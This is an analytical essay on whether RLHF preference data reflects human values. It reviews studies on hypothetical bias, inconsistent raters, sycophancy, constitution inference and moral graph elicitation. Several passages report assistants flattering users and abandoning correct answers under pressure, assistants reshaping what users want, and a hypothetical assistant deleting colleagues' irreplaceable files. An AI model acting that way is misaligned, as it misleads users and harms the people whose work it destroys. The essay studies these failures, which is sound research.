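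The folder assistant's developer could do something similar by copying the folder, letting the assistant wipe the copy, and showing the user the result. The user would see what had been deleted without anyone losing anything. But she wouldn't see the colleague come looking for a contract on Monday, because a generated example can show only the consequences that the developer's model of the environment includes.

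### How far hypothetical answers are off

When nothing is at stake, people's answers err in fairly predictable directions. Their answers about gambles, for example, make them seem more willing to take risks than they are, as in Holt and Laury's comparison of real and hypothetical payoffs.

*Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports three experiments, one in a laboratory and two in the field, each with a different product. People probably overstated what they would pay when they didn't have to buy anything. In the laboratory experiment, people making hypothetical decisions were also less likely to say they had considered whether they needed the product, and they focused relatively more on the technique and other works of the artist who made it. Anchors, such as an arbitrary number that people see before naming a price, affected only the hypothetical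 decisions.

The error can also be very small. In *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment*, Aoki and Akai (2022) had people in Japan choose between mandarin oranges that differed in price and carbon emissions. Participants valued cutting emissions by one gram at 0.53 yen in one version and 0.52 yen in another. These versions were apparently the laboratory experiment with real purchases and the hypothetical survey in the same setting. The figures might be so close because oranges are cheap and familiar, or because participants chose between priced options instead of naming a price.

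Hypothetical choices may also be more reliable about what matters most to people than about how much they would give up for it. *The Impact of Environmental Sustainability Labels on Willingness-to-Pay for Foods*, a meta-analysis of choice experiments, treats its estimates as upper limits because they come from stated preferences, but says this bias should affect the relative importance of different features less. The meta-analysis did not test this judgment, but it suggests a way to use described pairs. If the folder user consistently avoids descriptions of runs that lose files, the developer can be fairly confident that lost files matter to her, but less confident in the number of confirmations she says she would accept to prevent a loss.

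It isn't clear whether that number would be too high or too low. If she behaves like the shoppers, she will overstate how many confirmations she would accept, because she doesn't have to deal with them yet. The gambling results suggest she will understate the number, because she isn't yet afraid of losing a real file. Both errors may happen because people give too little weight to problems they don't have to face, but confirmations and lost files are both problems, and either could matter more to her.

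Watching the assistant wipe a copy of her folder wouldn't necessarily correct either error, because she would still have nothing at stake. The developer can check her answer about confirmations by letting her use the assistant for a week. But the developer may have no real choice of hers to compare with her answer about a failure that destroys the whole drive until that failure happens.

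## Whether the behaviour people choose is the behaviour they value

Suppose the folder user's choices between observed pairs turn out to be consistent by every measure the developer tries. The developer might then reason as follows:

1. Her choices are consistent.
2. Consistent choices express a preference.
3. Her preference expresses a value.
4. So an assistant trained on her choices will serve her values.

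Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, finds that current training methods rest on much the same reasoning, though it is often unstated. Developers treat preferences as concrete instances of values and expect a system that follows the preferences to follow the values too. But even when a person's choices are consistent, each of the later steps can fail.

### Answers with no preference behind them

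Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four kinds, according to what lies behind them.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | What a developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no opinion; the rater answers because somebody asked | leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | an opinion formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind | improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
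| Measurement artefact | a fault in the task, or a rater who misread it | fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | a real opinion, though perhaps not a firm one | train on it |

If the developer asks the folder user to choose between two layouts for the final report, she may have no preference and click on one anyway. If the developer asks whether the assistant may delete a colleague's old drafts, she may form a view as she reads the question. She might have formed a different view if she had just lost a file of her own.

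Constructed preferences still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that somebody who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. The Bradley–Terry model would give A a lead of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. But that lead could arise because the user thinks of her colleagues' files on three days out of four, or because the developer labelled run A "checks with you" three times and "interrupts you" once. In the second case, the score reflects the developer's wording. A developer could allow for unreliable raters by estimating how noisy each one is, but this would treat somebody with no opinion the same as somebody whose opinion depends on the label.

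To tell these kinds of answer apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a rater gives the same answer later, when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and when the options swap places. They would also check whether the rater takes a similar position on different items about the same value. Each check can catch something the others miss. For example, a rater who always clicks on the left will repeat every answer on a retest if the options stay where they were, but only half of them if the developer shuffles the options each time.

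The researchers applied some of these checks to existing data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to measurement artefacts and one to a genuine but unsettled preference. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

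These counts don't show how common each kind is among all answers, because the researchers chose the cases for their large differences. The classification also depended on their judgment. They distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by content, and assumed that nobody could have a real view about a greeting. Their finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from how they defined the term.

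The researchers tested the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. It included three pairs of requests that the researchers judged to have the same meaning but different wording. A person's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

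A developer might respond by dropping the least consistent raters, but that would also remove many of the lenient ones. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters judged requests 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random noise around a shared opinion. The scale may explain part of the pattern, because somebody who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether dropping inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

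Answers can also pass all these checks and still mislead the developer. Suppose everyone takes a polished final report as a sign of careful work. They will pick the run with the more polished report again next week, with the runs in either order, with the question reworded, and for other folders. They will agree with one another, so the data will look good. The developer can infer that the choices have a consistent cause, but not that the cause is a preference for careful work. To find that out, the developer would have to tell people how the assistant had done the job and see whether they still chose the same run.

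### What somebody cares about and what they believe

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it, or an overall judgment that it is better. Consistent choices show that a person has the disposition. A value is closer to the overall judgment, though that judgment also depends on what the person believes about the options.

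Suppose run B saves the user 20 minutes but might lose a colleague's file. She would give up $L$ minutes of her own time to prevent the loss of a file, and she thinks run B will lose one with probability $q$. Considering only these factors, she picks run B if

$$qL < 20.$$

Suppose one person would give up 100 minutes to avoid losing a file and thinks run B has a 10% chance of losing one. Another would give up 1,000 minutes but thinks the chance is 1%. Both will pick run B, because for each of them the expected loss is equivalent to 10 minutes. If the chance is really 10%, run B suits the first person, but the second loses the equivalent of 100 minutes on average, five times what the run saves. An assistant trained on their choices would treat them alike, because both chose run B.

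More choices of the same kind would not show whether people value what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann about how much observers can learn from behaviour. In the version of the Bradley–Terry formula that includes $\beta$, the probability of a choice depends on $\beta(u_A - u_B)$. Reversing the signs of $\beta$ and every utility score leaves this product unchanged. The data therefore fit a person who consistently avoids what she values as well as they fit one who pursues it. The first description is implausible, but developers can reject it only by assuming something about how people choose. They also need such assumptions to recognise ordinary mistakes.

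### Plans that people picked and plans that helped them

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people can tell which plans will help them answer questions. They gave 126 people mathematics and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by a language model. Participants read both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The researchers then assigned them one of the two plans at random, regardless of their choice. Participants had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for mathematics and a search engine for trivia.

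The experiment covered 300 questions and produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan. Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would have known the answer the second time. The researchers judged which plan was more helpful by combining how often people answered correctly on the first try with how long correct answers took, and adjusting for each person's skill.

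The majority preferred the more helpful plan for 52.0% of the mathematics questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions. Choosing at random would have given 50%.

Noise in the measure of helpfulness may explain part of this poor result. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the researchers may sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as better when the two were close. But some of the difference in helpfulness was predictable. When an AI agent followed the trivia plans, the plan it did better with also helped people more in 62.7% of cases. People also generally did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked, and this comparison doesn't rely on the labels.

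People favoured plans with fewer steps and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. Surface features like these accounted for 12–14% of the variation in preferences but almost none of the variation in helpfulness. Familiarity may have misled people too. In one question, people had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each. One plan used totals for all 15 games. The other divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points a game, then subtracted 4 for the free throws and 10 for the two-point shots, leaving 9 points, or three three-pointers. Most people preferred the plan with the totals, but only 30% of those who used it got the right answer on their first try, while everyone who used the other plan did.

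Participants knew that the aim was to answer correctly and quickly, and the 12 best performers each won $50. The researchers could therefore show that people were mistaken about which plan would achieve an aim they had accepted, without having to decide what people ought to want. People might have judged more carefully if their choice had determined which plan they received. A retest would probably not have exposed the mistake, because people can easily repeat a rule like "take the shorter plan".

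Reward models trained on preferences can learn the same habits. On the trivia questions, six existing reward models agreed with people's preferences 60–66% of the time but identified the more helpful plan only 51–53% of the time. The pattern is less clear in the mathematics results, where two of the six models identified the more helpful plan slightly more often than they agreed with people's preferences.

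### Approval of an assistant that disagrees

People's aims are harder to establish when they talk to an assistant about their opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They told two others to be agreeable, one mildly and the other even at the expense of accuracy. The fourth had no special instructions.

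| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Improvement in users' writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 |

The accuracy figures come from a standard set of questions in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. Without that pressure, all four versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. The ratings, on five-point scales, come from 200 people who each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Another 198 people each wrote two emails, got feedback from one version and revised their drafts, which a different AI model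 marked from 0 to 5.

People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Their emails improved by similar amounts whichever version they used. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft, the researchers estimated the objective version's advantage over the version without special instructions at 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The average improvement was 0.30 points, so the study could have missed an advantage half that size.

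This is weaker evidence of a conflict between approval and accuracy than it appears from the table, because the study measured accuracy, approval and writing quality in separate tasks. Nobody in the study gave a high rating to an answer that the researchers knew was wrong, and a question about the four-day week has no agreed right answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this, and also that their instructions changed both the assistant's tone and how often it agreed. Participants might have accepted the same disagreement from a warmer assistant.

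Approval didn't always increase with sycophancy either. Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher approval ratings than the version without special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated views 72–80% of the time in the researchers' tests.

The objective version may also have made some participants less sure of their opinions. Participants ended 13.9% of their discussions with it less confident than before, compared with 3.6% for the version without special instructions, although this result was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Someone who wants an assistant to test their reasoning might count this as a success but still find the conversation less pleasant, and a satisfaction rating would reflect only how pleasant it was.

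### Choosing the assistant that agrees

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, asked 500 adults in the United States to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Each participant then had a three-turn conversation with each of a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of GPT-4o. The researchers labelled the versions A, B and C in random order and didn't say how they differed. When asked which version they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations detectably affected their choice.

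People who chose the sycophantic version were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best. They were also more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say their version was the easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to mention objective advice.

The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave "most useful advice" as a reason. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people preferred the sycophantic version because it made them feel understood and not because of the quality of its advice. That conclusion goes a little beyond the comparison, since many people who chose the sycophantic version may also have thought its advice was the most useful.

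Two of the team's other experiments help to interpret the choice. In one, 228 people rated how important different kinds of support would be from either an AI system or someone close to them. People asked about a friend or relative rated care and validation as considerably more important, while both groups rated practical advice about equally. In the other, 391 people discussed a situation with the sycophantic or the neutral version. The sycophantic version gave more care, validation and certainty, but no detectable extra help with information. So people who choose the sycophantic version seem to be choosing a kind of support that people say they want more from friends than from AI systems, though they may still value it from an AI system.

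### Three replies on behalf of the choosers

People may value feeling understood for its own sake. Somebody who has just ended a friendship may want sympathy more than advice, and may still think a year later that this was the right thing to want. A researcher who judges the conversation only by how useful the advice was would then wrongly treat the wish for sympathy as a weakness.

This reply has some force, but participants in the choice experiment didn't know that one assistant had been instructed to agree with them. For many people, sympathy is worth having because it comes from somebody who could have disagreed. An assistant that always agrees gives them the feeling of sympathy without that possibility. Researchers could test this by explaining how each version works and letting people choose again. If some people still picked the sycophantic version, that would be good evidence that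 they value what it offers.

The longer-term evidence is inconclusive. Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it. The researchers picked topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help somebody. Compared with the neutral group, people in the sycophantic group felt more understood by the assistant and felt better after talking to it. They didn't feel more understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. The small difference in social satisfaction, an exploratory measure, is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that people who enjoyed the sycophantic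 assistant had chosen against their own values.

A second reply is that people may not hold the values they profess. Truthfulness was the most common request in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, but people may ask for it because they think a sensible person should. Someone who asks for honest criticism and then picks flattery may have asked to seem sensible, in which case her choice is better evidence of what she values than her request.

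Researchers have known since the 1930s that people's actions often differ from their stated attitudes, as Li notes. But this difference doesn't show which of the two reflects a person's values. Li points out that circumstances can constrain what people do, and people sometimes give up one value for the sake of another. People's choices can also conflict with each other. A user might turn on a "challenge me" setting in the morning and switch to a more flattering assistant in the evening. Both are choices, so giving actions more weight than words doesn't determine which one to follow.

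The third reply is that anyone who overrides people's choices must justify the standard they use instead. Balepur and colleagues warn that training assistants only to be helpful could be paternalistic, like making people eat their vegetables. Their own study largely avoids this problem because it judged plans by an aim that participants had accepted. Ibrahim and colleagues used people's own reports about their social lives, though the researchers decided which reports to collect. Naveed and Fain treated an assistant that keeps its position as more reliable, which is reasonable when the user is pressing it to accept a factual error but harder to defend in a discussion of the four-day week.

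*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes much further, proposing a non-negotiable "objective floor" that would take priority over what people want. It accepts that this would rule out a vast number of preferences people actually have. Somebody would have to decide what the floor contained, and could get it wrong.

The folder's developer would face this difficulty if they decided that the user "really" values caution and made the assistant ask before every deletion, even though she keeps choosing run B. It would be less intrusive to tell her that run B deleted a colleague's only copy of a file and let her choose again. If she switched to run A, she would be applying her own standard with better information. If she didn't, the developer would have less reason to think she had misunderstood the options.

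### Preferences as the target or as evidence

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF's use of preferences in place of values to the economic theory of revealed preference, which assumes that people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences. Economists have also measured welfare by how well people's preferences are satisfied. The theory is attractive because nobody has to guess at other people's motives or rank their aims for them.

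However, much of the data used in RLHF fits revealed preference theory poorly. Raters usually answer questions such as whether a reply follows the instructions or might cause harm. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes these as judgments of how good something is as an example of its kind. A rater can judge a reply to be an excellent sales email without wanting anyone to send it. An economist could therefore accept the theory and still deny that raters' comparisons reveal what the raters value.

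*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also objects to preferences as a description of values, because a preference records that one option is better but not in what way. The paper contrasts preferences with concepts such as health or beauty, which describe a thing as well as evaluate it. Suppose one user prefers run A because asking first is considerate to her colleagues, and another because she distrusts software. They make the same choice in the shared folder, but in a private folder the first would be happy for the assistant to delete duplicates without asking, and the second would not. A developer who knows only which run each preferred cannot predict this difference.

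The paper still describes reward learning as suitable for narrow tasks in which people readily weigh one consideration against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework. Choices about the layout of the assistant's final report probably belong in this group. An assistant trained on those choices could serve the user well enough even if nobody knew why she preferred one layout.

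It is much less certain that an assistant trained on people's choices will serve their values when it works across many tasks for a long time, because people's preferences change. If a user's preferences change because she has learned something, the developer can aim for what the user would want if she were better informed. But people also choose to change what they value, for instance by practising an art in order to appreciate it, and sometimes their values drift. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that in these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, so the developer cannot choose between them by asking which are better informed.

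The assistant may also cause the change. In the three-week study, people normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among people who used the sycophantic assistant than among those who used the neutral one. People also felt more understood by the sycophantic assistant over time, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. A developer who measured this increase might take it as evidence that the assistant was serving people better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that succeeds by changing what they want. Training can add to the problem by strengthening whatever people reward. For example, Kirk and colleagues' models became more sycophantic after training on people's ratings.

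*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that developers aim for the standards of a good assistant and treat preferences as evidence about how to meet them. A good assistant would be uncertain about what the user wants and would not assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another. It would make sure she was well informed but leave hard choices to her, and it would let her values change without manipulating them. It would also refuse to harm other people on her behalf. The paper suggests that RLHF already works partly this way, since raters apply criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness instead of reporting what they want for themselves.

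*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) disputes this solution. It expects preference data to remain important, partly because there is so much of it. It agrees that such data cannot reveal people's values when a choice is hard and they have no preference between the options. For example, a traveller who cannot rank Lisbon and Barcelona may book Lisbon anyway. But the paper argues that the standards of a role can also conflict, with no common measure for settling them, so replacing preferences with standards doesn't remove the difficulty.

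This objection seems partly right. If the folder user is torn between speed and safety, a good assistant can explain the risks and let her decide. It cannot leave the decision to her when its duty to follow her instructions conflicts with its duty to protect her colleagues' files, because that would favour one side. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone affected negotiate the standards in advance. They could agree, for example, that nobody's only copy of a file may be deleted without that person's consent. But the agreement will not cover every conflict, and the negotiators may be unable to rank the duties themselves.

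*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* also rejects preferences as the target. It argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead to bad results for society, and considers this a deeper problem than preferences describing values badly. It also warns that people with bad values could negotiate standards that endorse those values. These objections apply to serving people's values without limit, however accurately developers measure them. If everybody in the office sincerely cared more about finishing early than about one another's work, an assistant that served their values would keep deleting files.

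## Asking for reasons and principles alongside choices

The folder user's choice of run B doesn't show her reason. The developer could ask her for it, or try to work it out from her other choices. Either way, the aim is a written principle, such as "interrupt people only when a mistake can't be undone". The user can read a principle and object to it, which she can't do with a utility score.

Developers can also train models on principles. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers according to a list of principles called a constitution. A model then uses the same list to judge pairs of answers, and developers train on those judgements.

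### Working out principles from choices alone

Inverse Constitutional AI starts from people's choices between pairs of answers and looks for a constitution that would explain them. A language model reads a sample of the pairs and suggests principles that could account for each choice. The method groups similar suggestions, then has a model apply each principle to many pairs to measure how often the principle favours the answer people picked. Finally, a model uses the best principles to try to reproduce the choices.

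*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with six language models on three collections of choices between AI answers, including PRISM. On average, the models reproduced 64.5% of the choices that hadn't been used to find the principles, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Very different principles could reproduce people's choices equally well. The models DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each derived a constitution from the PRISM choices. DeepSeek's principles included showing an understanding of the user's concern and fully playing a character, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice about cash flow. The two constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices, respectively. The researchers picked this example because the scores were so close, so it shows that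 this can happen but not how often.

A user's choices don't show which of two principles they hold if both principles always favour the same option. If every run with fewer confirmations also finishes sooner, "interrupt less" and "finish sooner" will fit the folder user's choices equally well. To tell which one the user holds, the developer needs a pair in which the two conflict, such as a run with fourteen questions that finishes in a minute and a run with no questions that takes an hour. The developer can design such pairs only for explanations they have thought of.

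Some principles also fit by coincidence. In one test with 520 training comparisons, the median principle in the constitution applied to only about two of them (0.4%), and the median accuracy was 100%. On new comparisons, the median accuracy fell to about 60%.

Even a correct list of principles may not determine what the assistant should do. Suppose the principles in the user's constitution are to protect colleagues' files, finish quickly and interrupt rarely. Run A protects the files, while run B finishes quickly and interrupts rarely. Run B wins if each principle gets one vote, but run A wins if protecting files takes priority. In the tests, the choice of a language model given the whole constitution matched a majority vote of the principles only 73.4% of the time.

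Models also disagreed about what a single principle meant. When two models agreed that a principle was relevant, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which answer it favoured. But when one model applied the same principles twice, its judgements matched only 80.5% of the time, so most of this disagreement wasn't due to differences between models.

When the principles are vague, a model may use its own idea of a good answer, which could help explain why two different lists of principles scored about the same. Clifford and colleagues therefore argue that a constitution should be evaluated together with whatever applies it. A developer could estimate how much the list contributes by having the same model judge the same pairs without any principles.

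The researchers also tried to improve the principles by dropping weak candidates early and rewriting borderline ones using examples where they fail. The new principles often include exceptions; one, for example, favours concrete details unless the user asks for brevity. Majority voting with these principles reproduced 64.6% of new choices, up from 60.7%, and agreed with the model reading the whole list 78.4% of the time. It wasn't clear that different models agreed more often about what each principle favoured. The rewriting seems to make principles easier to combine, but it can't show that people chose for those reasons.

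### Asking people for their reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) considers people's explanations alongside their choices. It uses HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters compared AI answers and wrote down why they preferred one. In one example, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The first answer says it doesn't speak that language and asks for English. The second, longer answer asks what the two words mean. The rater preferred the second. A developer who saw only the choice might conclude that the rater wanted more detail, but the rater wrote that the first answer seemed "a little snarky" and dismissive.

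The method combines these reasons with the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour that people wrote for PRISM before their conversations. It produces a constitution as follows:

1. A language model rewrites each reason or description as one or more general principles.
2. The method groups principles with similar meanings. For the PRISM descriptions, it uses a form of grouping designed to represent different values in proportion to how many people hold them.
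3. A language model summarises the most central principles in each group.
4. The method scores the summaries. Those based on reasons score well if they predict the raters' choices, and those based on descriptions score well if the principles in the group are very similar.
5. It selects the five best from each source.

If a principle based on reasons applies to $n$ comparisons and predicts $c$ of them correctly, its score is

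$$\frac{c}{n+9}.$$

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that applies to six comparisons and is right in all of them scores 6/15 = 0.40, while one that applies to 100 and is right in 70 scores 70/109 = 0.64. This should remove many of the principles that fit only a couple of choices by coincidence.

Bell and colleagues include the PRISM descriptions because reasons for a choice mostly concern differences between the answers. If both answers are safe, nobody will give safety as the reason for choosing one. Words related to safety appeared in 2.5% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 10.7% of the PRISM descriptions. For fairness, the figures were 0.7% and 11.5%. Part of the gap was to be expected, since a description of ideal behaviour covers more topics than a reason for one choice.

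To evaluate the new constitution, the researchers showed it to 51 people alongside one that the inverse method had produced from the HelpSteer2 choices without the reasons.

| Question | New constitution | Inverse method | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer personally? | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Which would you prefer for governing AI in the United States? | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Which has better moral grounding? | 43 | 2 | 6 |
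| Which could a diverse community better accept? | 25 | 10 | 16 |

This doesn't show that asking for reasons helped, because half of the new constitution came from the PRISM descriptions. The new constitution included instructions to be impartial and avoid harmful information, while the other was mostly about clear, detailed answers. When people explained their preferences, they favoured the new constitution in all 70 answers that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the researchers would have to leave out PRISM and compare two constitutions based on the same choices, one with the reasons and one without.

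The same problem affects the models the researchers trained. When they gave the models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model. The PRISM principles could account for that difference too.

Another 50 people rated individual principles without seeing either full constitution. The inverse method's principles scored slightly higher on all nine measures, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Bell and colleagues conclude that people care about how the principles in a constitution work together. A simpler possibility is that the inverse method's constitution was repetitive. Two of its ten principles asked for clear structure and two for detail, so principles that are each reasonable alone cover very little as a set.

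### Reasons that people make up

The rater who called an answer snarky may have chosen the other one for a different reason without knowing it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason.

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and explained choices they hadn't made. Some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers call this choice blindness.

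Raters of AI answers could make similar mistakes. A rater who prefers an answer because it is longer may say that it was more helpful. Raters with no opinion may still give a reason because the form has a space for one.

Sometimes people do report their reasons accurately. In Morris and colleagues' study of homes and films, people's reports matched their choices fairly well. But explaining a single choice from scratch is probably harder than rating a list of named features.

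Bell and colleagues say that written reasons bring their principles closer to the raters' true reasoning, but they didn't test whether the reasons were accurate. The scoring step offers some protection because a principle has to predict choices to score well, but a principle based on an invented reason can still pass. If friendly answers tend to be longer and raters are choosing by length, "be friendly" will predict many of their choices. The researchers also scored the principles on the same choices that the reasons came from, which makes the check easier to pass. They didn't check the principles from PRISM this way.

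An invented reason can still be useful. Suppose the folder user picked run B because she saw it last, then said she picked it because assistants should take responsibility for a job. Her stated reason doesn't explain her choice, so it may not predict her next one. But she may sincerely believe it, and if she still endorses it on reflection, it could be one of her values. Her choice of run B provides no evidence for that value, though, so the developer might as well have asked her about it directly.

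The developer can test a user's stated reason by changing the feature she cited. If she says she chose run B because it didn't interrupt her, the developer could show her a version of run B that interrupts her and a version of run A that doesn't. If she still picks run B, interruptions probably weren't her main reason.

### Asking which value is wiser

In moral graph elicitation, the method proposed in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, a chatbot asks people what they would consider important if they had to respond to a difficult request themselves, rather than asking them to explain a choice between two AI answers. In the trial, 500 Americans each picked one of three requests. The requests came from a Christian girl who wanted advice about having an abortion, a parent who wanted to know how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone who asked what weapons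 the January 6th rioters used.

If a person answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing the slogan protects, when the person last acted on it, or what somebody they admire would pay attention to. GPT-4 then writes a "values card", which lists what the person looks for when making such a choice, and the person can edit it. The card leaves out purely practical considerations. If someone is choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend, the card could include whether the place allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open. In the trial, 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

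The folder user might first say "always ask first". If asked about a time she cleared out someone else's things, she might remember looking for work they couldn't replace. Her card could then list "work a colleague couldn't recreate" and "signs that someone still uses a file". An assistant could apply these considerations in cases where asking first would be pointless.

The method then compares values. GPT-4 writes stories about someone who moves from one value to another in a particular context, and participants say whether the person became wiser. The new value counts as wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances that against something else, so that the person no longer needs the old value in that context. For example, the folder user's colleagues might read about someone who used to ask before every deletion and now asks only about files that nobody could recreate.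 If most participants say the person became wiser, the method draws an arrow from the old value to the new one.

The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows, which together form the moral graph. The researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. If people judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, some of A's support passes to D, even if nobody compared D with B. In the abortion scenario, women who had considered or had an abortion most often described a value called "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. The researchers take this as a sign that the method can bring out expertise without choosing experts in advance. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

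The paper argues that a values card is harder to fabricate than a slogan, because only somebody who has lived by a value knows what to look for. The chatbot's questions about past choices may help, but people can misremember why they made those choices, and GPT-4 writes the card for them. Participants overwhelmingly said that their values expressed what they cared about, which shows that they endorsed the cards but not that the values had guided their choices. The developer could test whether the values guide choices by using each person's card to predict which AI answers they would choose.

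The votes on wisdom have a similar weakness. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so people may have been responding to a persuasive story. The paper acknowledges this risk. It also reports that the graph contained only one small cycle, but GPT-4 proposed the changes that people voted on, so some of the graph's order may come from GPT-4. Researchers could check whether the stories swayed the votes by showing half the participants each story in reverse. If those participants also thought the person had become wiser by returning to the old value, the votes would be weak evidence about the values.

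The paper also tested whether values transfer between situations. Participants approved 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two. The values may generalise well, or the cards may be so easy to agree with that they seem to fit almost any situation.

### Comparing people's judgments with a written specification

A developer that already has written principles can use people's choices to look for mistakes in them. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged AI answers to prompts where the ideal behaviour is open to dispute. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored ready-made criteria and wrote some of their own. OpenAI had designed three of the four answers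 to reflect different opinions about how to respond.

GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so participants didn't have to read the document themselves. They agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

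The 80% figure depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that the model's training included data about human preferences, which probably influenced its interpretation. The model may have agreed with people partly because of that training, even where the document was vague.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In the automated one, a model read people's rankings and explanations, proposed a change, and checked whether GPT-5 Thinking's rankings moved closer to people's when it applied the new wording. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed a change, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported it. The second method was slower, but the researcher caught some points the automated method missed, such as people wanting the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

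The automated method partly protects against invented reasons, because a proposed rule has to fit people's rankings as well as their explanations. The researcher's method checked proposals against the explanations, so an invented reason that many people shared could count as support for a proposal. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have accepted the wording.

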